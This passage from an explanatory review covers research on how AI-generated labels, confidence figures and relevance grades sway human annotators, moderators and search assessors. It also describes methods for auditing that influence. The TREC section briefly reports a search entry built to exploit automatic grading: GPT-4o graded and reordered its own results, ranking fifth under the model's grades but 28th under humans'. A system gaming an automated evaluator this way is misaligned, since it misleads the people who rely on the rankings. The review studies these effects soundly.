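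Horowitz and Kahn gave each person a single score based on a short quiz about AI, how much they had heard about it, and their experience of programming and using AI. People with the lowest score had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after an AI suggestion. The chance rose to 25 percent at somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 percent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how well they understand it.

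Very few people scored near the top of the scale. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Changing an answer is also not a mistake when the suggestion is right. The results for participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds are a better sign that knowledge of AI helps. Of the answers they changed, about half were improvements among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

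People who did well in the practice rounds changed their answers less. Those who got all five practice aircraft right switched after 18 percent of AI suggestions, and those who got none right switched after more than 25 percent. Everyone had the same five rounds, so the difference reflects skill or confidence more than practice. The crowdworkers in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study are a better example of practice. They became more accurate without help, and the assistant's evidence then no longer improved their accuracy significantly.

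Familiarity with AI is also different from a favorable attitude toward it. An engineer who builds classifiers may know a great deal about them and be either enthusiastic about them or distrustful. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, a favorable attitude toward AI predicted fewer caught errors.

### Pathologists who had already judged the case

Long experience does not stop people from moving toward a machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology specialists, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate on the screen. Because the study used images and numerical estimates, its results may not carry over to labels such as "noun" or "hateful", where a reviewer can't move part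 of the way toward the machine's answer.

A statistical model of the second set of estimates gave nearly equal weight to the specialist's earlier judgment and to the AI's:

estimate with AI ≈ constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

A specialist who first said 20 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 60 percent would typically end up near 40 percent. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it.

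Moving halfway can be sensible, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. With the AI's help, the specialists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a laboratory may also need to know whether a sample contains enough tumor cells for a genetic test, for which Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25 percent. Most of the specialists' switches to the AI's side of that threshold were mistakes. In 38 of 560 judgments, or 7 percent, they followed it from the right side to the wrong one, and in 29 they followed it from the wrong side to the right one.

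The weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group judged the images twice without AI. A fresh estimate and the AI's estimate both depend on how many tumor cells are in the image, so the AI's estimate would get some weight even if nobody had seen it. The countdown may also have made the specialists' first estimates less reliable, which could explain part of the AI's greater weight under time pressure.

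More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. Reliance was measured from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), and it fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience brackets, which ran from under five years to over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest bracket. According to the paper, experienced specialists may also make too little use of good advice.

### How an expert can resist better and still lose

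An expert can catch more of a machine's mistakes than a novice and still become less accurate by seeing its labels first. Suppose a machine labels 1,000 texts and gets 900 right. Working alone, an expert would misjudge 30 of the texts and a novice 250. When they see the labels first, the expert rejects 9 of the correct labels and accepts 25 of the wrong ones, making 34 errors in total. The novice rejects 45 correct labels and accepts 60 wrong ones, making 105 errors.

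| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors unaided | 30 | 250 |
| Right labels rejected, out of 900 | 9 | 45 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 100 | 25 | 60 |
| Errors with labels | 34 | 105 |

With the machine's labels, the expert's error rate rises from 3 to 3.4 percent, while the novice's falls from 25 to 10.5 percent. The expert is better than the novice on every line of the table, but had far fewer errors for the machine to prevent. If unaided errors are spread evenly across the texts, the labels prevent 18 of the expert's errors where the machine is right and add 22 where it is wrong. For the novice, they prevent 180 and add 35.

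By the break-even calculation from the earlier example of 1,000 posts, these invented figures mean that the labels help the expert only if the machine is right more than about 92 percent of the time, and the novice only if it is right more than about 64 percent of the time. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the expert has to catch at least 79 of its 100 mistakes to avoid losing accuracy, while the novice could accept all 100 mistakes and still finish with 145 errors, well below 250.

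Fort and Sagot's two annotators fit this pattern, since a good tagger's labels helped only the less accurate one. The journalists fit it too, since they started at 88 percent and had little room to improve. A project might still show its experts the labels, because four extra errors in 1,000 texts may be acceptable in exchange for faster work. Showing them the labels would be a poor choice when making a gold standard, because the extra errors are the machine's own.

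### Comparing experts and novices across studies

The Snapchat moderators' accuracy did not change significantly when they saw false explanations, while the New York crowdworkers adopted most of GPT-4's labels. Expertise may not explain this difference, because the two groups did different tasks. The moderators were applying a company policy to posts with planted mistakes, and the crowdworkers were choosing among 20 loosely defined themes. Reviewers of any expertise look more vigilant when the machine's mistakes are obvious than when they are subtle. Pay matters too, because a person who earns the same for every item has a reason to hurry, while a salaried moderator may have to answer for a bad decision.

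Comparison is difficult even when two studies share a task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the survey group 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent, based on a model that adjusts for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

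The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. The public came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one academy and took part for a little course credit. The cadets also got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right. The public got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to refuse advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

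Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. However, the 702 members of the public completed about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 1,592. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the first answer and there was nothing to reject. If so, the figures can't show whether the cadets' caution made them miss good advice.

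Comparisons between separate studies therefore can't establish how much expertise protects reviewers from the machine's influence. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. In the studies of Bangla tagging, news and pathology, the more expert people followed the machine less, but knowing the subject did little to protect the policy experts who labeled interviews with GPT-4's help.

Researchers could test the effects of training and practice by randomly assigning novices to receive more or less of each, then having them judge the same texts with and without machine labels. They can't assign someone to be a journalist or a doctor, but they could have doctors and lawyers each judge both medical and legal texts, so that every participant was an expert on half the material and a layperson on the rest.

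## Experiments that vary the confidence shown with the label

The reviewer of the football comment might see "hateful, 90%" or "possibly hateful" instead of just "hateful". If the stated confidence is reliable, the reviewer can check the doubtful labels closely and the rest quickly. If it is too high, the reviewer will rush through labels that need a closer check.

Machines produce confidence figures in different ways. A classifier gives every possible label a probability, and its confidence is usually the probability of the label it chose. A team can ask a language model the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes up, as Google DeepMind did with its fact-checking assistant. A language model can also state its confidence as part of its answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that language models often write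 phrases of confidence or doubt, but that these phrases poorly reflect how often the models are right.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, researchers group labels by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that are right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, use a common summary of the gaps, the expected calibration error:

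calibration error = sum over groups of (labels in group ÷ all labels) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a machine marks 1,000 labels as 90 percent certain and gets 75 percent of them right. It marks another 500 as 60 percent certain and gets 60 percent right. The gaps between certainty and accuracy are 15 points and zero. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels, which is 1,000 ÷ 1,500 × 15, or 10 points.

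A confidence figure can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. A machine that is right 75 percent of the time and marks every label "75%" is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help the reviewer choose which labels to check.

Because of the 15-point gap in the first group, anyone who believes the 90 percent will expect 100 errors among the 1,000 labels, but there are 250. If reviewers accept 45 percent of wrong labels, about 113 errors will remain, instead of the 45 that would remain if there were only 100 errors.

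The labels may then not be worth showing. With labels that are 75 percent accurate, the reviewers in the earlier example of 1,000 posts would make as many errors as they would without labels, and three-quarters of their errors with the labels would repeat mistakes in the labels.

### An AI that is ten points too sure

That calculation keeps undercorrection at 45 percent, but people who see a high confidence figure may also check less. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with photographs of cities. For each photograph, 126 people chose one of three cities, saw an AI's answer with its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in all three groups of participants, but its average stated confidence differed between them.

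| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy over first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the confidence shown was ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit. They accepted more of the AI's wrong advice when it was overconfident and rejected more of its right advice when it was underconfident. Only 26 percent of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem.

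In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognized the miscalibration. They adopted the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected its right advice more often, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve. They seem to have trusted the AI less in general instead of subtracting ten points from its confidence, as they needed to do.

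### Certainty and correctness in fact-checking

In an experiment published in January 2026, Warren and colleagues varied both the certainty and the correctness of an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Their 208 crowdworkers each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a verdict of "true" or "false" and a certainty percentage from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model. They could open two pieces of evidence before choosing to use the verdict or do more research.

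| | Share of verdicts used |
|---|---|
| Certainty above 50% | 62.6% |
| Certainty below 50% | 46.5% |
| Verdict right | 73.4% |
| Verdict wrong | 35.7% |

People followed verdicts more often when the certainty shown was high, but whether the verdict was right made more than twice as much difference. The certainty figure averaged 73.5 percent for the four high-certainty verdicts and 36 percent for the four low-certainty ones, but half the verdicts in each group were wrong, so people can't have used the figure to tell which were right. They more likely used the evidence, which participants said was the basis for 68 percent of their decisions, compared with 31 percent for the certainty figure.

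The 16-point effect of certainty is doubtful because each claim was always shown with the same certainty. The effect comes from comparing four low-certainty claims with four others, and people may have hesitated over the low-certainty claims for other reasons. One low-certainty claim was that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. The AI correctly called it true with 35 percent certainty, but one piece of evidence was that an average scone contains only a fifth of a woman's daily calories and a sixth of a man's.

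The two options also make the results hard to compare with other studies. Someone who chose to do more research may have thought the verdict was wrong, or may only have wanted another source. The 35.7 percent is a reasonable measure of undercorrection, but the 26.6 percent of correct verdicts that people did not use overstates overcorrection. No group worked unaided and every group saw the certainty figure, so the experiment can't show whether the verdict or the figure helped.

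Some of the figures must also have puzzled readers. The AI labeled the claim that a windmill could never generate the energy used to build it as false, with 31 percent certainty. Since the only options were true and false, a reader could take this to mean that the claim was 69 percent likely to be true, in which case the AI should have labeled it "true".

The explanation is that the 31 percent was not a probability. Warren and colleagues derived certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible answers:

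entropy = −sum over answers of (probability × log probability)

The model could answer "true", "false" or "not enough information". The most likely of three answers must have a probability of at least 33.3 percent, so 31 percent can't be the probability of the model's preferred verdict. The paper doesn't include the formula for converting entropy to a percentage. If the team scaled it so that equal probabilities meant zero certainty, a model that put 70 percent on "false", 25 percent on "true" and 5 percent on the third answer would appear to be 32 percent certain. But the instructions told participants that the score showed how confident the AI was that its verdict was correct, and most people would read that as a probability.

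One group also saw a written explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. These participants used 32 percent of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 36 percent for those who saw only the confidence figure. However, the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used verdicts. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory.

### Good calibration without better decisions

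Showing people a model's confidence may not make them more accurate, even when that confidence is well calibrated. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowdworkers to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made their own prediction and then decided whether to keep it or take the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The team had checked that these figures were accurate.

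Participants who saw the model's confidence took its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80 percent, as intended. Those who did not see it took the prediction about equally often at every confidence level. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and machine mistakes. When the model's confidence was high, the case was usually easy and people already agreed with it. When its confidence was low, people were unsure too, and their own predictions were no better than the model's, so relying on their own judgment helped little. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a small gain.

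Confidence figures should therefore help most where people know something the machine doesn't. Such knowledge may be necessary, but it isn't enough. In the DeepMind study, unaided people judged the doubtful sentences more accurately than the assistant did. But when the assistant was wrong about one of these sentences, people who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than the unaided group.

### "I'm not sure, but"

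The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to label-first presentation because people saw the AI's answer before recording their own. In September 2023, 404 crowdworkers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. A control group saw no AI answers. The other three groups saw answers collected that July from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For two of these three groups, half the answers opened with a phrase of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

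| | Same answer as the AI | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without phrases of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal phrases | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person phrases | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Seeing the AI's answers lowered accuracy by about ten points, and the first-person phrases recovered most of the loss. The impersonal phrases had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. According to an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

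The phrases can't have helped by marking the wrong answers, because the team attached them at random. In the first-person group, people were about equally accurate on answers with a phrase of doubt (75.7 percent) and without one (73.6 percent). The phrases may have worked as a general warning about an AI that was no better than chance. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same warning might have led people to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

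The exact wording also matters. *I'm Not Sure, But* compares only two forms of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tests several dozen phrases with trivia questions and reports the share of people who relied on an AI's answer after each one. The share was 4 percent after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92 percent after "I'm completely sure it's". It was 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 percent after "I'm pretty confident it's", although most people would call these synonyms. Some of that gap may be chance, because all the shares are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Still, a team that turns percentages into words should test how its own reviewers interpret them.

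### Effects on the reviewer's own confidence

Some projects ask reviewers how sure they are and send the texts they doubt to a second person. This works only if a reviewer's confidence reflects their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li and colleagues had 270 people make 120 income predictions in three rounds of 40 and rate their confidence in each prediction. In the second round only, after making and rating their own prediction, participants saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, which averaged 80 percent.

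In the second round, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's, even though they were rating predictions they had made before seeing its answer. It stayed closer in the third round, when the AI was gone. Their accuracy averaged 64 percent and did not change. In the first round, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later rounds the correlation was close to zero. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence made their calibration worse.

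The effect was weaker for participants who learned after each prediction whether they were right, and it was no longer significant for them in the third round. Annotation projects rarely have the correct answers needed to give such feedback, except on a few test items.

No group went through all three rounds without the AI, so practice may account for some of the change. Li and colleagues argue that the AI didn't just make everyone more confident, since some people whose confidence started above the AI's average became less confident. But people with unusually high or low ratings in one round tend to give more ordinary ones in the next, with or without an AI. The experiment by Warren and colleagues fits the idea that the machine's confidence raises or lowers people's own, at least within a single judgment. Participants rated their confidence in their own decision at about 5.9 out of 7 when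 the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

### Withholding the doubtful labels

A project could leave out a doubtful label instead of marking it as doubtful, and let the reviewer judge the text unaided. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (October 2026) studied how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, while others knew their AI would advise them on only some.

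When the AI sometimes gave no advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice it did give, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of reconciling each piece of advice with one's own opinion, which confident people don't have to make when there is no advice. When the AI always gave advice, confident people also accepted less of it as the session went on, and withholding some of the advice reduced that decline.

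This is only indirect evidence about labels. The advice was always sound, so participants had no errors to catch, and accepting more of it could only help. If expert reviewers became more willing to accept labels that were sometimes wrong, they could leave more errors uncorrected. The team also withheld advice at random. This kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, but it left out the main reason for withholding advice, which is that doubtful advice is more often wrong.

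Withholding labels below some confidence threshold, or sending only those labels to people, depends on the machine being unsure when it is wrong. A study of TikTok comments from April 2026, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), suggests that relying on this is becoming less safe. The team trained small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' accounts. Some learned from crowdworkers' labels and others from labels by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the open model Qwen3.5. The team then tested them all on comments that people had labeled.

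| Source of the training labels | Share of the classifier's errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% |

If people review only the labels a classifier assigns with less than 90 percent confidence, they will miss 11 to 30 of every 100 errors by a classifier trained on GPT-5.2's labels, compared with 2 to 14 for one trained on crowdworkers' labels. These ranges cover four types of classifier. In three of the four, training on GPT-5.2's labels gave better overall scores, so a team that looked only at those scores would choose the classifier whose errors are harder to find.

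One comment that the classifiers persistently got wrong reads, in translation, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by "Leitkultur" and an emoji that signals sarcasm. "Leitkultur" is a German term for a dominant culture to which immigrants should adapt, so the writer could be mocking either the demand to adapt or the tolerance. The classifier trained on people's labels chose the wrong reading with 88 percent confidence, and the two trained on the models' labels chose it with 94 and 92 percent. If comments classified with less than 90 percent confidence were sent to a person, only the first classifier would have sent this one.

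Hakimi and colleagues conclude that training on a model's labels inflates confidence in general. But the classifiers trained this way learned from about 25,000 comments and the others from 3,800, so the amount of training data may explain part of the difference. The table also reports what share of errors were confident, which doesn't measure calibration. A reviewer who sees "hateful, 90%" needs to know what share of such labels are errors. To find out, a project would have to check a random sample of its confident labels against judgments from people who had not seen the labels.

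## Evidence from working annotation and moderation projects

Annotation teams and platforms rarely collect judgments from people who have not seen the machine's labels. They usually record only the machine's label and the reviewer's final decision. They can calculate how often the two agree, but that rate isn't enough to establish whether reviewers are copying the machine's labels or checking them properly.

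In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, reviewers who saw the labels first kept 855 correct labels and accepted 45 wrong ones, so they agreed with the machine on 900 posts. Expert reviewers who never saw the labels and misjudged 1 percent of posts would agree with it on 892. Agreement is about 90 percent in both cases, even though the first group repeated 45 of the machine's 100 mistakes and the second would repeat only one.

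Many systems also send people only some of the texts. A platform may publish harmless posts and remove blatant abuse automatically, leaving reviewers with the doubtful cases, where agreement is probably lower. If it sends them only posts flagged as hateful, nobody reviews the hateful posts the machine missed, so those mistakes never count as disagreements.

### Ten comments from AOL

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared decisions by an AI, professional moderators and users on ten real comments from the news site AOL. Two comments represented each of five problems: violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing someone's private details). The AI belonged to OpenWeb, the company that runs the comment system. It either published a comment and sent it to a moderator for checking, or held it until a moderator approved it. The moderator made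 the final decision. Later, 863 registered users said in a survey whether each comment should stay up, giving 8,588 judgments.

| | Share published | Agreement with users |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 7 of 10 comments | 64.7% |
| Professional moderators | 5 of 10 comments | 54.3% |
| Users | 66.1% of judgments | – |

Barnoy concludes that users were closer to the AI than to the professionals. The whole gap in agreement comes from the four comments on which the AI and the professionals disagreed, and two of those account for about 85 percent of it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap, 9 to 11 points, reflects differences among users but not among comments, so the result could easily change with a different set of ten comments. A system that published everything would have matched users 66.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI did.

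The AI and the professionals agreed on six comments. Given how many each published, they would have agreed on five by chance, on average. The article does not say whether the moderators saw the AI's decision. They may have been able to work it out, because a comment the AI had passed was already live when they checked it. *Behind Thurrott.com*, an account of moderation on another site that uses OpenWeb, describes a setting that publishes comments at once and also lists them for review, but it doesn't establish what AOL's moderators saw.

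The study therefore can't show whether the AI influenced the moderators. If they knew its decisions, they didn't simply approve them, since they overruled four in ten, and if they didn't know, its influence can't explain their agreement on the other six. "Hold" also means that a human should check the comment, not that it should be removed, so a moderator who approves a held comment hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake.

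The users saw neither the AI's decision nor the moderator's, but they are not a proper control for the moderators because they read the comments without the surrounding thread and gave their own opinion, whereas the moderators had a policy to apply. In about a third of the users' decisions to keep a comment, they said it was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. A proper control would be other professionals who applied the same policy to the same comments without any sign of the AI's decision.

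### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

When a working system shows a label only above an arbitrary cutoff, researchers can estimate the label's influence by comparing items just above and just below the cutoff, which should be much alike except for the label. Wikipedia has a filter that flags edits when a model's score for likely damage passes such a threshold. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) uses these thresholds to estimate the flag's effect in 23 language editions. Editors reverted flagged edits more often, and the increase was larger for edits by established contributors, who otherwise attract less suspicion.

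Attention may explain part of this effect. Many edits get no careful review, so a flag can lead someone to open an edit they would have skipped, without changing what they think of it. Other editors were also less likely to undo the revert of a flagged edit. That could mean the flags led to better decisions, or that they also influenced the people who might have objected.

### Three ways of grading search results

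The most detailed comparison in a working project comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Teams run their systems on the same queries to find passages that answer them. NIST's assessors grade the passages from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing at least part of an answer), and these grades determine how the systems rank.

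*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes several procedures the organizers tried in 2024. Assessors graded passages for 27 queries from scratch. For another 29, a tool called UMBRELA, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, first removed the passages it graded 0, and assessors judged the rest without seeing its grades. For a further 30, UMBRELA removed passages in the same way, but assessors saw its grades and could change them. Comparing the last two procedures comes close to isolating the effect of seeing UMBRELA's grades.

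The paper compares rankings of the 77 entries with a measure called Kendall's tau:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

The table compares UMBRELA's ranking of systems with the assessors', using a score that is higher when a system puts the most relevant passages near the top of its first 20. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a tau of 0.89 means they order about one pair of systems in 18 differently.

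| How assessors worked | Tau, all queries combined | Tau, average for single queries |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| After filtering, grades hidden | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| After filtering, grades shown | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Showing the grades did not bring the overall ranking of systems closer to UMBRELA's, but it seems to have brought the rankings for single queries closer. Differences on single queries can cancel out across about 30 queries, so a label may influence many judgments without changing which system ranks first.

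The size of this influence is uncertain because each procedure covered different queries, which the assessors chose themselves. When the team repeated the calculation on random two-thirds samples of the queries, the single-query figures for the two filtered procedures varied by 0.08 or 0.09 in either direction, nearly as much as the gap between them. Assessors also still rejected many of UMBRELA's choices, giving a 0 to about 28 percent of the filtered passages when its grades were hidden and 24 percent when they were visible.

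Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that automatic grades can replace human ones when the goal is to rank systems, and that having people edit the automatic grades brings no obvious benefit. But they had no queries that two people graded independently, so they could not check whether UMBRELA differs from an assessor more than two assessors differ from each other. The filter also kept assessors from seeing, and so from correcting, passages that UMBRELA had wrongly graded 0.

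### Does the source support the sentence?

The same event included a second task, without a filter. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), assessors judged whether a cited passage gave a sentence full support, partial support or no support. Assessors who worked from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56 percent of 6,742 pairs. Those who saw GPT-4o's label chose it for 72 percent of 4,165 pairs, though the two sets of pairs again came from different queries.

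The extra agreement came from a drop in disagreements involving "partial support", as one would expect if labels mainly influence borderline judgments. Cases where GPT-4o chose "full support" and the assessor chose "no support" did not decline, making up 5.9 percent of pairs judged from scratch and 6.3 percent of those judged with the label visible.

Assessors who followed GPT-4o may often have been right. Another person re-judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Where the first assessor had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, this person agreed with GPT-4o 52 percent of the time and with the assessor 37 percent. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. However, Thakur and colleagues rechecked only disagreements, so they could find correct labels that assessors had rejected (overcorrection) but not wrong labels that assessors had accepted (undercorrection).

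### Objections to letting a model grade

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that no system can score higher than the answer key. A new search system therefore loses points when it finds a relevant passage that the grading model overlooked. Soboroff accepts that human answer keys have the same limit, but search systems are meant to match human judgment, and the grading model may also be part of the systems it grades. Soboroff, who works at NIST and co-wrote the 2024 comparison, suggests that a model could instead look for assessors' mistakes. But the software shouldn't just prompt assessors to confirm that they meant "relevant", because people tend to trust the computer too much.

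In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) point out that the high overall tau depends partly on weak systems that are easy to tell apart. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, which means about a quarter of the pairs swapped order. They also describe an entry that was built to exploit automatic grading and used GPT-4o to grade and reorder its own results. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the assessors'.

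Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results by UMBRELA's grades. The systems improved according to the assessors' grades, but UMBRELA's grades no longer ranked the systems reliably. Among the top five, the ranking was closer to the reverse of the assessors' (a tau of −0.40). This is an extreme case, because the simulated systems were scored with the same grades they had used to reorder their results. With only 27 queries, two groups of human assessors might also disagree about the order of the best systems. The study examined only fully automatic and fully manual grades, so we don't know how much of a system's unfair advantage would remain after people edited the automatic grades.

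Later work has not settled the argument. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Mackenzie (2026) found that models consistently gave high grades, often with high confidence, to passages that did not meet the searcher's need. If reviewers accept such grades, they will mostly err by grading too high.

The next year's evaluation used longer requests and a group of models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' overall ranking of the search systems was again close to the assessors', with the same two systems first and second in both. The match was less close for individual requests. In a separate contest for automatic graders, the best entries agreed with the assessors at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34.

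Even the most manual scoring of written answers began with key facts that models had extracted and assessors had edited. Nobody wrote a list of facts from scratch, so the evaluation can't show how much the models' choice of facts influenced the final scores.

### Hiding the label on a random sample

A project can measure the influence of its own labels by hiding some of them. Suppose reviewers judge 10,000 posts, and the software hides the label on a random 500 but keeps a record of it. The reviewers choose the same label as the machine for 78 percent of the posts where it is hidden and 90 percent of those where it is visible. Showing the label has therefore raised agreement by 12 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points:

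margin = 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 9,500) ≈ 0.037

This comparison needs no gold standard, but it measures only how much the labels changed decisions. Finding out whether they made decisions better or worse requires people who have not seen the labels to check a sample from each group. The 500 unaided judgments are also useful for testing the model, because testing it on labels it helped to produce inflates its scores.

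The software must choose at random which posts to show without the label, not by day or by reviewer, and must hide every clue to the label on those posts. If the queue contains only posts that the machine flagged, reviewers know the label without seeing it. Adding a random sample of unflagged posts solves this problem and also turns up abuse that the machine missed. The comparison is still limited, because reviewers who are used to labels may judge differently without them than people who have never had them.

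### Planting wrong labels

A hidden sample contains few of the machine's mistakes. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, a project would have to establish the correct answer for about 4,000 texts to collect 200 mistakes. It is quicker to take 200 texts whose answers are already known, attach wrong labels and mix them into the queue. If reviewers accept 90 of the 200, undercorrection is 45 percent, give or take about 7 points:

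margin = 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.069

The true rate is then probably between 38 and 52 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many planted errors. The formula treats the 200 decisions as independent, so the real margin is wider if a few careless reviewers account for most of the acceptances. If ten reviewers saw 20 planted errors each, the margin for each reviewer would be about 22 points, which is far too wide to rank them.

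Two additions make the result easier to interpret. First, other reviewers can judge the same 200 texts without labels. If 30 of their answers match the planted label, the unaided error rate is 15 percent and overreliance is 30 points, give or take about 8 points. Second, reviewers should also see correct labels on texts with known answers. If they reject 10 of 200 correct labels, overcorrection is 5 percent, give or take 3 points.

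The 45 percent applies only to the kind of error the project planted. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, people caught most of the misspelled figures but missed most of those that broke the definitions. The best source of planted errors is therefore the machine's own past mistakes, in roughly their usual proportions. Texts with known answers may also be easier than most, particularly if the project chose ones on which several people agreed, which would make reviewers look more careful than they are.

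Planted errors should be rare enough not to change how people work. Among 10,000 labels with 500 real mistakes, 200 planted ones would raise the error rate from 5 to 7 percent, which might make reviewers more suspicious. The project must also correct the planted labels before using the data. On a live platform, a moderator who accepts a planted label could take down a harmless post or leave a threat online, so planted labels should be shown on copies of old posts, and decisions about those copies should not affect the site.
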